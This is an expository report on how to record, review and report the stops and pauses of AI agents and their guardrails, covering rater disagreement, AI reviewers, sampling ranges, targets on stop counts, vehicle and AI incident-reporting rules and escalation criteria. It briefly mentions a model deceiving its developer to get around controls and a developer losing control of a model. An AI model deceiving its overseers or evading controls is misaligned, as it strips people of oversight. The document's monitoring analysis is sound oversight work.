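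Reliability was lowest for ratings of whether the chatbot had been clear about its limits. One psychiatrist gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. In 163 of the 170 cases where the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2, and averaging those scores gives a 3, which matches neither standard.

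Jafari and colleagues seem too pessimistic about the labels when they conclude that better measurement cannot resolve such differences. Anyone can check whether a reply contains a reminder that it comes from an AI, and the two psychiatrists would probably agree nearly every time. They disagree about whether to require one, and a company has to decide that in its policy, ideally before it asks anyone to rate replies. The coefficients are also low partly because the scores are lopsided, as with kappa. When one rater gives almost everything a 2, another rater has little variation to match. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how common each view is in the profession.

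When reviewers disagree about values, keeping every label preserves information that a majority vote discards. A vote gives the same label to a stop that seven of ten reviewers call warranted and a stop that all ten approve. With the individual labels, the operator can see that three reviewers called the first stop needless, and can find out whether they missed something or care more about delays.

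### Language models as reviewers

Paying ten people to read every stop is too expensive, so many companies now use language models as reviewers. These models also disagree with one another. When Oesterling and colleagues had five older models, including GPT-4o, label replies about drugs and weapons, every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. If a company switched from one model to another, its measured rate of unsafe replies could therefore change even if the replies stayed the same.

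A worse problem is that an AI reviewer can miss most defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports on an AI reviewer that checked deployed agents handling transactions in conversation with customers. The reviewer caught about 20% of defects. In one batch it found none, while human reviewers confirmed 23.

The correction formula doesn't help when the reported rate is zero, because the numerator becomes $s_p - 1$, which is zero or negative, so the corrected rate is at most zero. For batches where the reviewer did find defects, the paper suggests that the true rate was three to six times the reported one, but describes this as only an order-of-magnitude estimate. One reason is that the 20% is the share of defect types the reviewer caught, whereas the formula needs the share of individual defective turns caught.

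*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes a method that works better when the AI reviewer is poor. People label a random sample, and the AI model labels both the sample and everything else. In its simplest form, the estimate is the human rate in the sample plus the difference between the model's rate in the rest and its rate in the sample. Suppose people call 20% of 200 sampled stops unnecessary, while the model calls 30% of them unnecessary and 34% of the remaining 10,000. The estimate is 20 + (34 − 30) = 24%. The full version multiplies the difference by a weight that shrinks when the model's labels add little information. If the model finds nothing in either set, the estimate is the human rate, so the 23 defects would still count.

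This method treats the human labels as correct, so any bias the labelers share also biases the result. It also needs new human labels for each agent. With the correction formula, error rates measured on one agent can be reused for another if the reviewer is equally accurate on both, but that is a risky assumption. The psychiatrists disagreed much more when rating GPT-5's clarity about its limits than when rating the other three chatbots', even though they used the same scale and did not know which model had written which reply.

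## How a monitoring system should record and report these events

The monitoring system has to save the facts when a stop happens, because an operator can't recover them later if, for example, they were in a database that has changed every night since. Verdicts can come later, and the operator can find better reviewers even a year after the stop. Verdicts belong in separate fields, so that someone who disagrees with one can still use the facts.

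### A record for one stop

With invented details, the facts about the pause over "customers_old" might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Act | The agent asked the user whether to delete the table, and waited |
| Action held back | A command to delete "customers_old" |
| Trigger | A rule to ask before deleting any table the agent did not create |
| What the agent knew | The table's name, size and age. It had access to a log of which programs read the table, but had not looked |
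| Risk estimate at the time | 3% chance that a live program needed the table |
| Saved state | Copy of the database and conversation from just before the question, with the versions of the model and its rules |
| Cost of the act | One minute of the user's time, and 4 gigabytes of disk space still in use |
| What followed | The user answered no. No fault in the next 30 days |

The first entry describes only what the agent did, because wording such as "prevented a deletion" would include a judgment about what it achieved. The last entry covers a stated period because a fault could still appear when the accountants close the year's books.

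The versions matter because a later model may behave differently in the same situation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has a similar rule for manufacturers who use simulations to get driverless vehicles approved. They must store each version of the simulation software that produced data for certification, and be able to rerun a simulation that involves chance and get the same result.

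The verdicts go in a second table.

| Question | Verdict | Method | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the trigger valid? | Yes | The database log shows that an engineer created the table | High |
| Was the pause justified? | Yes, compared with deleting at once. No, compared with checking the access log first | Two reviewers who did not know what followed | Medium |
| Was it necessary? | Undetermined, probably not | Five replays of the deletion. No program inside the company failed, but the replays left out customers' software | Medium |
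| Did the agent carry it out well? | No | One reviewer. The agent asked someone who did not know what the table was for | High |

"Undetermined" means someone looked and could not tell, whereas an empty field means nobody has looked. If the accountants do ask for the table in December, a reviewer should add a new verdict with its date and leave the old one in place. Otherwise the company can't find out how often its verdicts turn out wrong.

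### A monthly report

Suppose the agent stopped 1,000 times in a month. The operator picks 200 of the stops at random, replays the blocked actions, and gets these results.

| Result | Stops |
|---|---|
| Necessary: harm followed when the action went ahead | 30 |
| Unnecessary: no harm followed | 105 |
| Unstable: harm followed in some replays and not in others | 15 |
| Impossible to replay | 50 |

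The 65 unresolved stops probably differ from the other 135, because the actions hardest to replay, such as payments and emails, are also hard to undo. Leaving them out and dividing 30 by 135 gives 22%, which may not hold for all 200 stops.

If the operator keeps all 200 stops, the share of necessary ones is lowest if none of the unresolved stops was necessary and highest if all of them were:

$$\frac{30}{200} = 15\%, \qquad \frac{30 + 15 + 50}{200} = 47.5\%.$$

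Sampling only 200 stops widens this range by about 4 points at the bottom and 6 at the top, to roughly 11% to 54% for the month. Replaying all 1,000 stops would remove the sampling error but leave the gap between 15% and 47.5% about as wide. The operator would learn more by investigating the 50 stops it couldn't replay. Suppose engineers settle 40 of them by asking the banks and customers concerned, and find that 20 were necessary. The range for the sample then shrinks to between 25% and 37.5%, which means the 22% figure was too low even for the sample.

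The unstable stops need different treatment, because replay does provide information about them. If harm followed in two of every five replays of these 15 stops, the operator can count them as about six necessary stops. The range is then 18% to 43%, with the 50 other stops still unresolved. These figures assume the replays are accurate, so an operator who knows how often its replays or reviewers err should correct both ends of the range.

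The report should show the share of justified stops next to the share of necessary ones. A manager who reads only that at least 105 of 200 stops were unnecessary may decide to loosen the rules, even if nearly all of those stops were justified given what the agent knew.

#### Reviewing more of the grave cases

Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 stops held back something grave. A random sample of 200 would include only about eight of them. The operator can instead review all 40 and a random 160 of the other 960. Suppose every verdict is clear, and 20 of the 40 and 16 of the 160 were necessary. Then 36 of the 200 reviewed stops, or 18%, were necessary. But each of the 160 represents six stops, while each of the 40 represents only itself, so the estimate for the month is 20 + (16 × 6) = 116 stops, or 11.6%.

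The operator has to define "grave" by the action the system held back, since nobody yet knows what that action would have led to. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, suggests looking at how much is at stake and whether anyone could undo the action. It classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible.

#### Sampling the actions that went ahead

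Reviewing only the agent's stops can't reveal harm from cases where it should have stopped but didn't. Suppose the agent took another 50,000 actions that month without stopping. Reviewers check 500 of them at random and find two that caused harm that a pause would have prevented. That suggests about 200 such actions among the 50,000, but with only two cases found, the true number could be anywhere from about 25 to 720.

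Combined with the 150 to 475 necessary stops, this means the agent may have caught anywhere from 17% to 95% of the harmful actions. Checking more of the actions that the agent rated just below its threshold for stopping would narrow the range, provided the operator weights them as in the example of the grave cases.

### When a count becomes a target

The number of stops is available every month without any investigation, so managers are likely to set targets for it. In the following invented case, the agent attempts 250 harmful actions each month, and the company changes its guardrail at the end of January.

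| | January | February, if the guardrail is more accurate | February, if it is only less strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| Harmless actions stopped | 800 | 400 | 450 |
| All stops | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Share of stops that were necessary | 20% | 33% | 25% |
| Harmful actions let through | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In both versions of February, the number of stops falls by 40% and the share that were necessary rises. A team with a target for either figure would be praised in both cases, even though twice as much harm gets through in the last column. The company can detect this only by sampling the actions that went ahead.

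Software that trains on a faulty score can learn extreme behavior, as when Liu, Jiao and colleagues' controllers learned to hand every customer over to a person. People can also meet a target in ways its designers did not want. In the University of Pennsylvania's trial, giving up on a blocked order counted as a success even if the patient needed the drug.

California has abandoned a count for similar reasons. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for automated vehicles, used to require companies to report every disengagement during testing. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), these reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety. In Waymo's simulations, hardly any of its disengagements led to contact, which supports that view.

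The count also favoured companies whose test drivers were less cautious. If two companies had identical software, the one whose drivers took over at the first doubt would report more disengagements than the one whose drivers waited to see what the car would do. Either could have lowered its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer. Whether or not any did, a fall in disengagements could mean better software or less careful drivers.

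### What authorities ask companies to report

#### California

The California DMV adopted rules that narrow which events companies count on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). When a test driver is on board, a company must now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. In driverless testing, it must report immobilizations, in which the automated system has stopped driving the vehicle.

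Companies also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. An event counts if the car decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. The DMV first proposed a broader definition, but narrowed it to avoid counting "benign safety maneuvers that could indicate responsive and appropriate behavior". Counting them might have led the public to mistake careful braking for poor driving.

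Each braking report includes the distance to the object ahead and the closing speed, so a reader can calculate the time to collision. The report also gives the type of object the system recognised, but this doesn't show whether the trigger was valid, because if the software mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the company will report a pedestrian. The DMV had planned to require a full description of what caused each event, but dropped the requirement because people would have had to compile the descriptions by hand. The DMV can still ask about individual incidents.

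The new counts leave out many unimportant events, but probably some important ones too. A car that brakes for a child on a street with a 25 mph limit falls outside the definition. If software makes a poor decision while working as designed, a company may not regard this as a malfunction, so some takeovers that prevented collisions, such as those before the four right turns in Waymo's simulations, might go unreported.

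The industry had opposed expanding disengagement reporting and argued for the replacement. Its criticism of the old count was sound, but the new one depends more on a company's judgement. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the department can now also limit a company's fleet size, area or speed when public safety requires it. A company therefore has a reason to classify doubtful takeovers as routine.

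#### The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles

The EU's deadlines for reporting problems with automated vehicles depend partly on the outcome. Manufacturers must notify the authorities without delay of a collision during automated driving if someone needs medical help, an airbag inflates or the damage exceeds a threshold. They have a month to report certain other problems that need a remedy, such as a vehicle driving outside the conditions it was designed for or failing to reach a safe stop when it had to. Once a year they report how often a longer list of events occurred per hour or kilometre, including failures that made the system ask an operator to intervene.

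It is unclear whether manufacturers must report near misses under this scheme. The regulation's definition of a "non-critical occurrence" includes emergency manoeuvres to prevent a collision, but the list of what to report doesn't mention them. The list only gives examples, so a manufacturer could report an emergency stop that spared a child or plausibly leave it out. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of these rules in March but not the reporting list.

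#### The United Nations draft

A UN regulation would bring similar duties to more countries by requiring manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment (UN News, 2026). The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the text on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The UN notified the participating countries on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months (United Nations, 2026).

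The working group has been debating how to separate facts from verdicts. *ADS guidance and interpretation*, from the vehicle-rules tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises a proposal to stop listing "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements, because the automated vehicle may not have caused the collision or the collision may have been unavoidable. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* includes another proposal, which adds that companies have to report collisions as critical occurrences anyway. Both points are right. A company can report a collision at once and decide later whether its system failed.

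Associations of vehicle makers and suppliers argue that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for storing detailed data from heavy vehicles over several months, and they would rather rely on signs of an actual collision (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). That would save storage, but if no other trigger covers hard braking, the system might store too little data to judge an emergency stop that avoided a crash.

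#### Laws on AI in general

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, though the EU has since postponed many of the Act's duties for such systems. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a guardrail stops an agent just before it wipes a hospital's records, no serious incident has occurred under this definition.

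The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) does not cover the separate duty that Article 55 places on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission has published a form for those providers too. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the form makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies a little less reluctant to report doubtful cases.

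California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, also bases reporting mostly on harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is reportable only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The only reporting trigger they found that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. As of April 2026, they knew of no binding AI rules that required companies to report near misses.

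| Rule | Acts it counts | Outcomes it counts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's old disengagement reports | Every return to manual driving | None, since collisions had separate reports | Included, but mixed with routine takeovers |
| California's 2026 rules | Takeovers after system failures, immobilizations, hard braking | Collisions | Only if they involve one of these acts |
| EU rules for driverless vehicles | Some requests for an operator to intervene | Collisions with injury or significant damage | In the definitions, but not named in the reporting list |
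| EU AI Act, Article 73 | None | Serious harm and breaches of fundamental rights | Excluded |
| SB 53 | Deception of the developer to get around controls | Most other triggers | Mostly excluded |

The vehicle rules come closer to what an evaluator needs because they cover both acts and outcomes, but none of them covers whether an intervention was necessary.

### Deciding which events to escalate

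A monthly report is too slow for some events, so a monitoring system also needs rules for alerting someone at once. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international coordination, and several of these criteria would also work inside a company.

Some events would trigger escalation before any harm is known, such as help with a chemical or biological weapon, the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model. The reasoning is that there is little time to act, the harm may be irreversible and the developer can't see what happens outside its own systems. Health authorities already take this approach with smallpox, where a single case requires notification.

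The framework also groups incidents that share a root cause. A company that looked at fifty blocked deletions one by one might dismiss each as minor, but if all fifty came from the same faulty instruction, it should fix that instruction before the guardrail fails to block a deletion. A separate criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness other systems may share.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five warranted escalation, two a lower-level alert and three no response. One of the two alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers took less than three minutes to reach an exposed database with about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm followed, so a rule that required serious harm would not have flagged the incident.

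One discarded case shows a weakness in the framework's design. Indian authorities had disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, and nobody had confirmed that the suspects used AI. The framework's first step is to establish whether AI was a cause, so the case was discarded. But investigators seldom know the answer in the first few days. An "undetermined" result with a review date would have kept the case open. The incidents were also a weak test of the framework, because its designers chose and judged them themselves.

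Gomez and colleagues borrow an idea from banks for dealing with harms that never take the form of a single event. Banks accept a normal level of fraud and investigate when losses exceed it. The same idea suits interventions. Suppose a company's guardrail usually blocks 20 attempts a month to delete live data, and the attempts are independent of one another. Chance alone would push the monthly figure above 30 about once in six years, so 31 blocks would justify an investigation. A fall to 10 or fewer would be about as rare and would also justify one, because the guardrail may have stopped working.

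### Cost, false precision and privacy

Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it, and that a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm the people who operate it. Software can fill in the facts, which make up most of the record, but human verdicts take reviewers' time. At 20 minutes per stop, reviewing 200 stops a month takes 67 hours, and reviewing 1,000 takes 333.

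Copies of the system's state also take up space. To save space, the operator can decide at each stop whether to include it in the random sample, and keep copies only for the sample and the grave cases. Choosing the sample later would require keeping every copy until then. The operator of an agent that stops 20 times a month doesn't need a monthly percentage, and can review the grave cases as they occur and pool the others over a year.

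The objection about false precision is valid for a report that gives only 22%. A range of 15% to 47.5% is harder to misread, and rounding the upper end to 48% loses nothing. The confidence labels are more of a problem, because a reviewer can write "high" next to any guess. The operator should test the labels by having a second team investigate some of the same stops by another method. If that team contradicts 20 of 100 verdicts marked "high", the label is much less reliable than readers will assume.

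Even a range this wide is often enough for a decision. If each stop loses 1 unit and a necessary stop prevents a loss of 100, the threshold is 1%, and even the bottom of the range is far above that. If a necessary stop saves only 4 units, the threshold is 25%, which lies inside the range, so the operator would need more evidence before deciding.

Privacy is the hardest of the three objections to answer. A saved state of the billing database contains the customers' names and debts. Even California's brief braking reports include the vehicle's identification number, the time, and the location to within about 10 metres. Someone who knew which robotaxi a passenger had taken could use these to work out where the passenger was. The EU's yearly reports avoid this by giving aggregated rates, and authorities that request the underlying data must keep it secure.

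A company can take a similar approach by replaying a stop on the customer's own computers, exporting only the verdict, and deleting the saved state after a fixed period. Some customers will still refuse to let anyone keep their data, and these may well include banks and hospitals, whose agents can do the most damage. The monthly report should include these customers' stops as unresolved, even though this widens the range, because leaving them out would hide some of the stops most likely to have been necessary.
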